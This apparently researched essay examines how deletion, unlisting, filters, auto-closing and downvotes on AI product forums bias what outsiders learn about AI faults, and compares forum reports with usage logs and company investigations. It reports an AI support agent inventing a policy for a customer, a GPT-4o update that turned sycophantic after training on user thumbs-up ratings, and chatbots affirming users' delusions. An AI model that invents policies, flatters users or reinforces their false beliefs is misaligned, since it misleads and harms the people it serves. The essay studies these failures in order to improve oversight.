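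Removing only fake posts can still bias a forum if moderators catch more of one kind than another. Suppose a forum has 450 honest complaints, 450 honest compliments, and 100 fake posts of each kind. If moderators remove 90 of the fake complaints but only 30 of the fake compliments, complaints fall from 50% of posts to 47%, even though honest opinion is evenly split. This can happen even if the owner is honest, since staff may simply examine criticism more carefully.

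Keeping ratings credible can also be profitable. In the eBay experiment, shoppers steered towards better sellers were more likely to return, and the freelancing site began collecting private feedback because it expected employers to be more candid. Ratings with a favourable bias can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl found in *Learning from Online Ratings* (2024) that eBay ratings reveal a seller's type after enough transactions. Readers can correct for unhappy buyers' tendency to stay silent if the bias is stable and they know the number of sales.

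An AI developer also needs honest reports to find faults, but it can read complaints without leaving them visible to customers. The freelancing site, for example, collected candid answers for ten months before it published any.

### What ownership adds

Most of the distortion in the eBay and freelancing data would probably arise whoever owned the site. Even on a site run by a charity, buyers would stay silent after a bad experience, employers would hesitate to harm a freelancer with a low rating, and standards would drift as people adjusted to one another's ratings. Independent AI communities have no special protection against these effects, and their members can put social pressure on one another just as easily.

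A company that runs the feedback channel for its own product can also select what people see by whether it is favourable. It can hold back low ratings, ask only happy customers for their views or attach conditions to early access. An independent moderator may delete criticism too, out of loyalty to a product or dislike of its critics, but usually does not profit from the product's sales or control the critic's account. Fashion Nova's queue is the clearest example of selection by a company, and it had a far larger effect than a few stray deletions could have.

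Owners also decide whether to correct biases they didn't create. eBay could calculate how many customers stayed silent, and the freelancing site knew that private and public opinions differed, long before outsiders could have found out. An owner that profits from inflated ratings may leave them uncorrected, even if it never deletes any.

Sterner points out that different causes can produce the same distortion. An eBay seller can reach 100% positive feedback because unhappy buyers say nothing, and a shop can come close by hiding complaints. A forum full of contented users is therefore weak evidence both of censorship and that the product works. To tell whether the owner is responsible for the lack of complaints, an outsider needs to know what moderators removed, how they treated comparable praise, and whether users had agreed to keep quiet.

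## What gets removed from communities about AI products

Outsiders can find out what moderators removed from a forum only if someone copied the posts beforehand. For Reddit, researchers long relied on Pushshift, an archive that copied posts and comments soon after they appeared. They compared the archived text with the live site, where "removed" replaces any comment that a moderator has taken down.

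Copying misses comments that are removed before they can be copied. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) collected moderators' explanations of removals, then searched Pushshift for the missing comments. It built a set of 52,000 conversations but could not find the text of another 21,000 removed comments. A word filter that blocks a message before anyone else sees it leaves nothing to copy. Pushshift later went offline, so these studies would be hard to repeat.

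### What volunteer moderators remove

*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) analyzes 2.8 million removed comments from 100 Reddit communities. For each community, the researchers trained a program to predict what its moderators would remove. They then sorted the comments that at least 85 of the 100 programs would have removed into eight kinds. Most kinds were forms of abuse, but one was criticism of moderators, often from members who objected to a removal or wanted moderators to explain themselves, and another was verbal attacks on Reddit. The data did not include the moderators' reasons, so the researchers had to infer what was wrong with each comment from its text.

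Two later studies seem to disagree about how often moderators remove comments about themselves. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) used archived copies from 100 randomly chosen communities in 2017 and 2018. For every removed item that mentioned the moderators, the average community had removed 102 that did not. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that in 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing the word "mod", and in 34% they had removed more than 80%.

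Both findings can be true. Suppose 100 of a community's 100,000 comments mention the moderators, who remove 90 of those and 9,180 of the rest. Comments about moderators then make up only 1% of removals, but they are about ten times as likely to be removed as other comments. A company could also truthfully say that complaints are a tiny share of what it deletes, even if it deletes nearly all of them. The word count is crude, since a "mod" can also be a modification to a video game, but it measures the share of such comments that readers lose, which is the more useful quantity.

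The best evidence that moderators' own opinions affect their decisions concerns politics. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) estimated the political leanings of Reddit users and moderators, using removed comments from 1.2 million users. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. The two groups were close overall. On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62, according to Dataconomy (2024). The bias arose in individual communities, and Huang told the University of Michigan's news service that it was not limited to one side (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*).

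Huang and colleagues also compared users who had lost a comment with similar users who had not. The censored users posted less about politics in the same community afterwards. This supports the idea that people learn to stop posting when their comments are deleted, although the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

An experiment described in Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* suggests how biased moderators can be. Participants decided which political comments to remove. Those whose personal identity was strongly tied to a political cause removed almost 30% of the comments they disagreed with and about 16% of those they agreed with. Other participants removed about 20% of each.

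For the strongly committed participants, the ratio of survival rates in the simple model would be 0.70/0.84, or 0.83, which would cut the odds of seeing an opposing comment by about a sixth. That distortion is small compared with the difference in reporting rates in Karaman's hotel data, where the unhappiest guests posted 6.5 times as often as lukewarm guests.

A large difference in removal rates can have a small effect on what readers see. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) reports that moderators of Reddit's r/bicycling removed 2% of comments under links to reliable news sites and 19% of comments under links to unreliable ones. The second rate is almost ten times the first, but the ratio of survival rates is again about 0.82, because most comments of both kinds stayed up. Moderation badly distorts what readers see only when it removes most posts of some kind. In the example of comments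 about moderators, where 90% disappeared, the ratio is 0.11.

These results may not apply to company moderators. The moderators in these studies were mostly volunteers, and much of the evidence concerns politics. An employee has a salary at stake, but may also have written rules and a manager who checks the work. Reddit archives also do not cover Discord servers or companies' own forums. No published study appears to have measured deletion in a developer-run AI community. To do so, researchers would need to copy posts as they appeared, then check whether complaints were deleted more often than other posts that were equally rude or off-topic.

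### Unlisted criticism on OpenAI's forum

Without such a study, the evidence about AI companies consists of individual cases. In *Why is OpenAI Community quietly unlisting legitimate technical feedback?*, a member of OpenAI's developer forum complains that administrators hide well-founded criticism of ChatGPT. An unlisted topic no longer appears in the forum's lists, but anyone with a direct link can still open it and see a notice that an administrator or moderator unlisted it. The member later added that the forum had automatically unlisted this post too and scheduled it for deletion within 24 hours.

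The stated reason in the automated reply described earlier was that the post looked off-topic. The author could ask for a review by flagging it.

The only evidence for a wider pattern is one person's complaint, which does not identify any of the other hidden topics. If those topics were about ChatGPT, either a neutral rule against discussing ChatGPT or a policy of hiding criticism would have hidden them. Checking whether praise for ChatGPT is also hidden would distinguish the two. The ChatGPT team does not monitor the forum, so it would probably have missed these posts anyway. The unlisting mainly affects other users, who can no longer come across a description of a fault they have also encountered.

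### A blocked word on Microsoft's Discord server

Around 1 March 2026, Microsoft's official Discord server for Copilot, its AI assistant, began rejecting messages that contained "Microslop", a mocking nickname for the company. A reporter posted a test message for Windows Latest's *Microsoft gets tired of Microslop, bans the word on its Discord* (2026). The message did not appear, and only the reporter saw a notice that it contained an inappropriate phrase. After the site publicised the block, users got around it with spellings such as "Microsl0p". Microsoft then restricted parts of the server, hid the message history and stopped many users from posting.

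Microsoft told Windows Latest and Kotaku (2026) that spammers had been flooding the server with "walls of text", so it had added temporary filters for certain terms and then locked the server while it built stronger safeguards. There was spam at least by the time the server reopened, when users were posting all sorts of material, some of it not safe for work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt by banning the word “Microslop”* (2026). The article also found that "Microslop" was no longer blocked.

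Microsoft says spam led it to add the filter, while Windows Latest says the filter came first and provoked users into testing it, after which the server became chaotic. Nobody has published the messages from before the filter, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. This is otherwise the best documented of the cases, because a reporter saw the filter at work and Microsoft confirmed both the filter and the lock.

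TechRadar's *Microsoft gets heavy-handed on Copilot Discord server, reportedly blocking 'Microslop' posts* (2026) accepts that Microsoft may set the tone of its own server, but calls the response draconian and likely to provoke more mockery. Blocking an insult removes little information about Copilot's faults, but the filter would also have blocked a detailed fault report that contained the word. Hiding the message history was more serious because it removed every earlier report in the affected channels from view for as long as the restriction lasted.

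### The deleted thread about Cursor's support bot

In April 2025, a programmer who used Cursor, an AI code editor, found that switching between computers logged them out. They wrote to customer support, and an agent called "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription. Sam was an AI system and had made up the policy. The user posted about the exchange on Reddit and on Hacker News, an independent discussion site for programmers, and Fortune reported a wave of cancellations.

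Moderators then locked the Reddit thread and removed the original post, according to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (Creative Collaboration, 2025), a republished Ars Technica report. eWeek also says the post was deleted. The coverage gives no reason for the removal. One innocent explanation is that moderators wanted to stop a false claim about Cursor's policy from spreading, though the claim had come from Cursor's own support address.

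The thread contained evidence of two real faults: the invented policy and a bug in the login system. The bug could create unwanted sessions on slow connections, and Cursor later fixed it, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Deleting the Reddit post did little to hide the story, because the discussion continued on Hacker News. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised there, said that the user had received a refund, and announced that the company now labelled AI replies to support emails.

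A Cursor employee likely removed the post from r/cursor in April 2025, but this is not established. The marketing agency Foundation, in *How A Branded Subreddit Helps Cursor Own BoFu Discussions*, counts more than 25 moderators, most of them Cursor employees, including a founding engineer and the head of community. By that description, r/cursor is a developer-run community, even though Reddit hosts it. But the description dates from later, when the community had 143,000 members, so it may not show who the moderators were when the post was removed.

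A Reddit community's name doesn't show who controls it. The Hive Index's *About Cursor Community Forum* quotes a notice on r/ClaudeAI stating that Anthropic does not control or operate the community. In *Your Brand on the /r/Replit Subreddit*, a user complaining to the coding company Replit about a moderator described r/Replit as run by fans but with two official company accounts among its moderators. An analyst who treats all of Reddit as independent of AI developers will misclassify some communities.

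Foundation also gives a commercial reason for leaving criticism up. Threads such as "Cursor pricing sucks" rank near the top of Google's results for searches about the product. If Cursor deleted one, people would still search for its prices and might land on a competitor's page, where no Cursor employee could reply. Foundation sells Reddit marketing and so has an interest in making company-run communities look good, but the surviving threads show that the moderators do not delete all prominent criticism. However, the most popular reply in a thread about a billing dispute alleged that employees quietly remove critical posts, and Foundation does not say whether this is true.

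### Removing posts to protect people

An independent community can also remove evidence of harm. In May 2025, the moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit community for people who want AI to advance quickly, announced that they had been quietly banning users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that they had banned more than 100 and had noticed an increase that month. One moderator blamed "ego-reinforcing" chatbots for encouraging unstable people.

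Such bans are understandable. A forum full of revelations is useless to everyone else, enthusiastic replies may make a delusion worse, and volunteer moderators cannot treat anyone. But the banned users' posts were evidence of a harm that people rarely recognise in themselves. Someone tracking this community through its visible posts could have concluded that delusions were becoming rarer in the same month that the moderators thought they were becoming more common.

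The moderators published an approximate count, which the companies in the other cases did not. The count cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many members used chatbots heavily or how many others had delusions and never posted. The moderators also judged people's mental health from their posts, and may have banned some who were joking or merely eccentric. Even so, the announcement drew attention to the harm sooner than quietly deleting posts would have.

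Privacy is another reason to remove a post. Someone disputing a charge may publish an email address or account details on a page that search engines index. Removing the post protects that person, and the company can still keep a private copy. Even a justified removal may therefore leave outsiders with a less accurate picture.

### Off-topic rules and complaint threads

Routine housekeeping probably affects far more posts than deletion does, though deletion gets more attention. A program on Cursor's forum detects posts about trouble logging in, hides them from the forum's lists and tells the posters to email support. According to the program's reply, which an annoyed user pasted into *Cursor Mod-bot overbearing* in early 2026, the forum team has no access to the login system. That is a sensible reason to redirect one customer with a locked account. But the April 2025 fault was a login fault,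 and an AI system answering support emails invented a policy to explain it. On the forum, other customers could have replied that they had the same problem.

Billing complaints are handled similarly. In *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, a user says the forum hides any topic about money right away. Staff eventually closed the 38-post thread because it had become a "catch-all" for unrelated problems. They asked members with technical faults to start separate threads and those with billing disputes to write to support. Staff left the thread readable and said they were discussing the criticism internally, so they were redirecting complaints rather than censoring them. Still, anyone who counts complaints on the forum will miss most billing complaints.

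Cursor welcomes "specific and constructive" criticism on its forum, but its rules allow moderators to remove "vague rants without substance". Cursor asks users to include steps to reproduce a fault where possible. Moderators can also remove duplicates and gather discussion of a major update into a single thread. These rules favour people who can diagnose software faults. A frightened user who writes only that the assistant "went crazy and wrecked everything" may be describing a worse fault than a programmer who attaches a screenshot of a misplaced button. The rules also suit AI faults poorly, because these can be hard to reproduce.

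Merging complaints into a single thread preserves more than deleting them, because each reply remains readable. But if moderators merge threads from 200 users, the front page shows one complaint instead of 200, and the details of a rare fault may be on page nine among arguments about price. An analyst who counts threads will conclude that complaints have collapsed, so the count should include replies.

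### Automatic closing on Claude Code's tracker

Anthropic's public issue tracker for Claude Code offers much better numbers because closed issues remain visible. *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale* (azkore, 2026), which Claude researched and wrote at azkore's request, counted 32,769 issues as of 14 March 2026, with about 2,000 new ones arriving each week. Only 18% were still open, and software had closed between 49% and 71% of the rest. The range is wide because checking who closed each issue would have required too many requests to GitHub.

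| Label on the issue | Days from label to closing | Issues closed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 3 | 10,069 |
| Autoclose (inactive for too long) | 14 | 5,502 |
| Stale (no activity for 14 days) | 14 | 3,147 |
| Invalid (not about Claude Code) | 3 | 918 |
| Needs more information | 7 | 15 |
| Needs steps to reproduce | 7 | 11 |

The timings for every label except "duplicate" also appear in a script Anthropic published. Someone whose issue is marked as a duplicate can stop it from closing by giving the program's comment a thumbs-down. Another program locks closed issues after seven days, so nobody can add that the fault is still there. Anyone who still has the problem must open a new issue, which the duplicate detector may match to the locked one. People can therefore report the same fault many times without any single issue gathering much support.

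One group of faults made renamed sessions disappear from the list of past conversations. azkore found 12 issues about this problem, with more than 70 comments and detailed diagnoses by users, but no replies from known Anthropic staff. Seven were closed by mid-March, although users said the problem remained. An Anthropic engineer did promise, on a broader related issue, to raise the reports with the team. The company may also have been working on the problem privately, which azkore could not have observed. azkore chose this example because it had gone badly, so it does not show how Anthropic treats a typical issue or a dangerous one.

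Anthropic has corrected some of this, according to its notes on the changes. Its closing script used to ignore replies, so it closed issues even after users had answered the warning. It also used to exempt feature requests with ten or more thumbs-up, but not bug reports with as many.

Maintainers who review issues themselves can also close them in bulk. Next.js' *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, reviewed old issues and closed 1,462 of them. People had 14 days to ask for an issue to be reopened, and only three were. The maintainers took this as a sign that most of their decisions were correct. It may also mean that people who had waited months for an answer had stopped following their issues.

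Closing an issue damages the evidence less than deleting a forum post, because analysts can still read it. More than four-fifths of the reports on Claude Code's tracker are closed, so an analyst who looks only at open issues will miss them. The closed issues include 10,069 labelled as duplicates, which preserve some of the repeat reports that other forums discard. But the duplicate detector may group different faults together, and locking issues prevents some repeat reports from being written.

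### Replies hidden by votes

Reddit readers can also hide a comment, because the site collapses comments that receive many downvotes. This may have happened when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on r/OpenAI. The session drew more than 1,200 comments, most sharply critical, and its opening post received over 1,300 downvotes. Many users were angry that OpenAI was switching them to a different model when a conversation seemed sensitive. The Decoder reports that staff answered few questions, and that OpenAI said downvotes might have hidden some of their answers.

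Here the votes hid a company's replies rather than complaints about it. They could just as easily hide a user's warning that an AI companion encourages dependence, if most readers love the companion. Votes measure what a community's regulars like, and The Decoder points out that r/OpenAI's regulars are unusually engaged and technical. OpenAI had designed the switching for a much broader group of users, many of whom do not know there are different models. Readers can still open collapsed comments with one click, so this filter mostly misleads people who skim a thread or use software that collects only the top replies.

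### How often moderators remove complaints

These cases became public because somebody objected. If a moderator deletes a post and its author doesn't object, nobody outside the company learns of it. Users also sometimes suspect a deletion that did not happen. In *My Recent Post about slow requests disappeared*, a member of Cursor's forum reported that a complaint had vanished from the search results and the list of posts. Others agreed that moderators seemed to be filtering out criticism, but another member replied that the post had been visible all along. Without a saved copy of the list, nobody could tell who was right.

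Almost none of the cases include the numbers needed to calculate a survival rate. Microsoft has not published how many messages its filter blocked, and OpenAI has not published how many topics its moderators unlist or how many of those were critical. r/cursor now receives about 2,700 posts and comments a week by Foundation's count, or roughly 140,000 a year, so one well-known removal in 2025 is compatible with almost any deletion rate. Whether moderators on these forums deleted one complaint in a hundred or one in two, the public record might look much the same, with a few angry threads, a few news stories and a great many posts that nobody had copied.

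## Forum reports checked against usage logs and investigations

In a few cases, an AI company has investigated a wave of complaints and published its findings, so outsiders can check whether the users were right. Researchers have also compared what people post about chatbots with records of how people use them. These comparisons give some idea of which faults users notice and which they miss.

### Complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026

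In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began complaining that it had become worse at programming. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes the company had made to the product.

| Change | Made | Undone or fixed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
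| A bug kept erasing Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Anthropic told Claude to keep its messages short | 16 April | 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, a bug cleared it again on every later turn, leaving Claude with less and less record of what it was trying to do. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, a complaint that had looked unrelated.

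The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. At first, Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the faults. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. An unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning then hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

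Anthropic says it was ultimately able to identify and fix the problems because of users who ran the "/feedback" command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Anthropic had a reason to flatter customers it had annoyed, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how much its tests missed. The report does not separate private feedback from public posts, so readers can't tell from it how much any one forum contributed.

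Some users were better placed than Anthropic's staff to find the bug. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 idle sessions open when the report came out, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026, in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Heavy users like him are probably over-represented on forums, which makes this kind of fault easier to detect but also look more common than it is.

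Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user and senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). Laurenzo found that Claude had begun reading less of the surrounding code before editing files. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden Claude's full reasoning from view rather than reduced it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

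InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that Anthropic's later report did not confirm everything in Laurenzo's analysis, but that the symptoms closely matched the three causes. However, Laurenzo dated the start of the shift to late February, before the first of the three changes.

Users were less reliable about motives. Many suspected that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse because it was short of computing power, which the company denied. The report can't settle the question, because lowering the reasoning effort saves computing power whatever the motive.

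User feedback had also contributed to the first fault. Some users had complained that Claude thought for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default for everyone. Users can notice and report a frozen screen more easily than a slightly worse answer. When users then complained about quality, Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the effort, but most people kept the default. In a usage log, their inaction would have looked the same as a preference for medium effort.

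Other complaints remain unresolved. InfoQ describes Reddit users who said that Claude Code was passing more work to Haiku, a cheaper model, than they expected. Anthropic's report does not address this complaint. Another user said that the instruction to be brief was still there after Anthropic announced its removal.

### The infrastructure bugs of 2025

Anthropic had dealt with a similar wave of complaints the previous summer. On 9 September 2025, it announced that it had fixed two bugs and thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped to find them (Anthropic's *Model output quality*, 2025). A technical report later that month described three bugs. The first sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the wording of answers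 worse than it should have been.

As in 2026, the bugs overlapped and produced what Anthropic called a "confusing mix of reports" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). The first bug began on 5 August and became more frequent on 29 August, but Anthropic did not open a public incident until early September. The company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

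Anthropic described the share of affected Sonnet 4 requests as small, but a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, about 40% of people who send 50 requests will encounter it at least once. A company's report that few requests were affected and widespread complaints on a forum could therefore both be accurate accounts of the same bug.

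After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but its tests also missed the 2026 faults, which were in different parts of the system from the earlier bugs. In both years, the company needed details such as the model, the date and the state of the session to tell apart several faults that all made Claude seem worse.

Neither report gives the number of complaints or the date of the first accurate one, so outsiders can't calculate a reporting rate or tell how long it took for someone to act on an accurate complaint.

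### The GPT-4o update that users rated highly

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It tried to please users even when this was bad for them, flattering them, fuelling their anger and encouraging them to act on impulse. Users' ratings had helped to cause the problem.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

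Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI's release checks also included no test for sycophancy. The company trusted the favourable ratings over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

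OpenAI's update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and people soon complained that the model was flattering them. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company says it was watching user feedback, among other signals, but does not say how much public posts influenced its decision. It had not announced the update in advance, so the first people to complain were probably not reacting to publicity, as they might have been after a major launch.

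Public posts may have revealed what the ratings missed because they reached people other than the user. A thumbs-up records whether the person who received an answer liked it. When someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot praising a terrible plan, strangers with no stake in the plan can judge the answer too.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when ratings are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, though these volunteers would be self-selected, like forum members.

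### High ratings for conversations that may do harm

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* provides broader evidence that users can approve of harmful answers. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might weaken someone's judgement by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

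Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude told users they were right to believe that they were under surveillance or were divine. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted or made moral judgements against their own values, which is unsurprising because the researchers identified many of those cases from expressions of regret.

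Each rating covered a whole conversation, so people might have liked Claude's warmth or fluency rather than the part that put them at risk. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. A company that relied on ratings would still have counted many of these conversations as successes.

Therefore, neither approval nor a lack of complaints is evidence of safety. The ratings are consistent with the earlier assumption that people rarely post about a harm they enjoy, but we can't use them to estimate how rarely, because rating a response is a different decision from writing a forum post.

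### What users notice that model judges miss

Users sometimes know things that a language model misses when it judges a chatbot's answers, though a developer might prefer a model judge because user ratings can mislead. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 real cases in which users had objected to a chatbot's answer during a conversation. They asked two other models to improve each answer, once with the user's objection and once without it.

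The larger model resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. The smaller model resolved it in 53% with the objection and 26% without it. The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with the objection had resolved the issue, and asked a strong model to compare the two answers. It preferred the one written with the objection in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The remaining cases included both ties and preferences for the other answer.

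The gains on real conversations are less certain than they look. An answer counted as resolving the issue if it did what the user had asked, which favored the version that included the user's request even when the user was mistaken. A human annotator also agreed only weakly with the automated scoring of these cases.

A second experiment avoided much of this problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into answers to difficult questions, so they knew what a correct repair required. Without feedback, the larger model repaired 86% of the answers. This rose to 90% when it was told only that something was wrong, 93% when it was told what was wrong, and 96% when it was also told how to fix it.

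All of this feedback came from conversations or simulations rather than forums. But if a user can help just by saying that something is wrong, a developer loses some information when moderators delete vague complaints. A vague complaint is most useful if the developer also has the conversation it refers to.

The findings also matter for usage logs, because researchers now often use models to classify them. In *Who's in Charge?*, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings. But the researchers had defined those harms in advance, and a user may object to something the classifier was never told to look for.

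### How common is emotional support?

In 2025, *Harvard Business Review* published a ranking of AI uses that put "therapy and companionship" first. Marc Zao-Sanders compiled it by reading Reddit and Quora posts, as well as articles, and counting those that described a specific use. The final order also depended on judgements of each use's usefulness and impact, according to *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025), reposted by Prevención Integral.

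Therapy and companionship ranked first among more than 100 categories but made up only about 4% of the data, as Zao-Sanders (2025) explains in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*. The article compares the forum data with usage logs from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the table below, the Anthropic figures for attachment and vulnerability come from the counts in *Who's in Charge?*.

| Use | Forum data | OpenAI's logs | Anthropic's logs |
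|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, or the nearest category | About 4% (therapy and companionship) | 1.9% of messages (relationships and personal reflection) | 0.3% of conversations (moderate or severe attachment to the AI); 2.1% (moderate or severe vulnerability) |
| Programming | 8% | 4.2% | 36% (including mathematics) |

The share for emotional support is about twice as high in the forum data as in OpenAI's. Zao-Sanders attributes the gap to differences in method, and differences in definition could easily account for it. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a sister is discussing a relationship but may not be seeking therapy. The units also differ, because one long conversation about loneliness can contain dozens of messages but might lead to one post or none.

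Anthropic's figures vary by a factor of seven depending on the definition. Attachment means the user has formed a strong emotional bond with Claude, often treating it as a therapist or romantic partner. Vulnerability means the user is in distressing circumstances, whatever they are asking for. Neither is the same as seeking emotional support, so there is no single true percentage in the logs to test the forum against.

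No single correction could turn the forum share for programming into an estimate for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The forum share is nearly twice OpenAI's but less than a quarter of Anthropic's, because the two companies have different customers.

*How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026), reposted on Bob Morris's blog, reports that the ranking's 2026 edition used far more examples (12,637) and added LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube as sources. Therapy and emotional support again came first, according to a Neodata Group article of the same title (2026). The larger sample can't correct for people's tendency to post about intense experiences. The new sources also make it harder to tell whether any change since 2025 reflects what people do with AI or where the researchers looked.

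Zao-Sanders argues that this emphasis on intense experiences is useful. People using pseudonyms may discuss private matters that company reports leave out, and later replies sometimes reveal how things turned out. When news stories about chatbot-related delusions appeared a few months after the 2025 ranking, how badly people were affected mattered more than how many were. This is a good reason to search forums for serious harms, but not to treat the ranking as a measure of how common they are.

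### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o's defenders were far more visible online than in OpenAI's usage figures. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between August 2025 and March 2026, or about 250 a day. That total could have come from around 250 people posting daily or more than 60,000 people posting once each. The collection excludes replies and any posts that were no longer available when Wu gathered the data.

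When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, assumed 100 million daily users and estimated that this was about 100,000 people. With 400 million daily users, the same share would be 400,000 people.

The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because after August 2025 OpenAI offered the model only to paying customers. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. The percentage leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o every few days but not on the day of the count.

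A small group can still matter for safety if the harm is severe and concentrated within it. Suppose 5% of 100,000 remaining users depended on GPT-4o so heavily that losing it put them at risk. That would be 5,000 people, but only 0.005% of 100 million daily users, too few to noticeably change an average satisfaction score. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing a support system.

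The posts give some idea of who was at risk. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Many other users described practical losses, such as work routines they had built around GPT-4o. The 27% is a share of posts, not of GPT-4o's users, but it does show that the attachment exists, even though users were writing to ask OpenAI to keep the model rather than to report a harm.

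Many campaigners said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, self-harm and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o and two newer models, and an automated judge scored the answers out of ten.

| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
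| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising crises but more likely to give unsafe advice. In a conversation with a minor who was harming themselves, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

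The campaigners may still have noticed a real change. The researchers instructed every model to be warm, which may have hidden differences in how the models normally behave. They also tested GPT-5-mini rather than the larger models available to paying customers, and the automated judge's ratings may not reflect what users meant by empathy. But the results suggest another reason to separate users' approval of a model from its safety, because users may have been campaigning for a model that was worse at detecting when someone was in danger.

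### The limits of logs and published investigations

Logs and investigations are useful checks on forum reports, but they are also incomplete. Zao-Sanders points out that a company's usage study covers only its own product and may exclude people who have opted out or are not logged in. Privacy rules limit what researchers can read. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations one at a time, so it could not show whether a user returned a week later in distress. If someone followed Claude's advice, regretted it and never told Claude, the log contains no sign of the harm.

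Logs can also record a fault without identifying it. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic had records of the affected requests, but a worse answer is not marked as the result of a server error. According to InfoQ, the company said it would build better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy.

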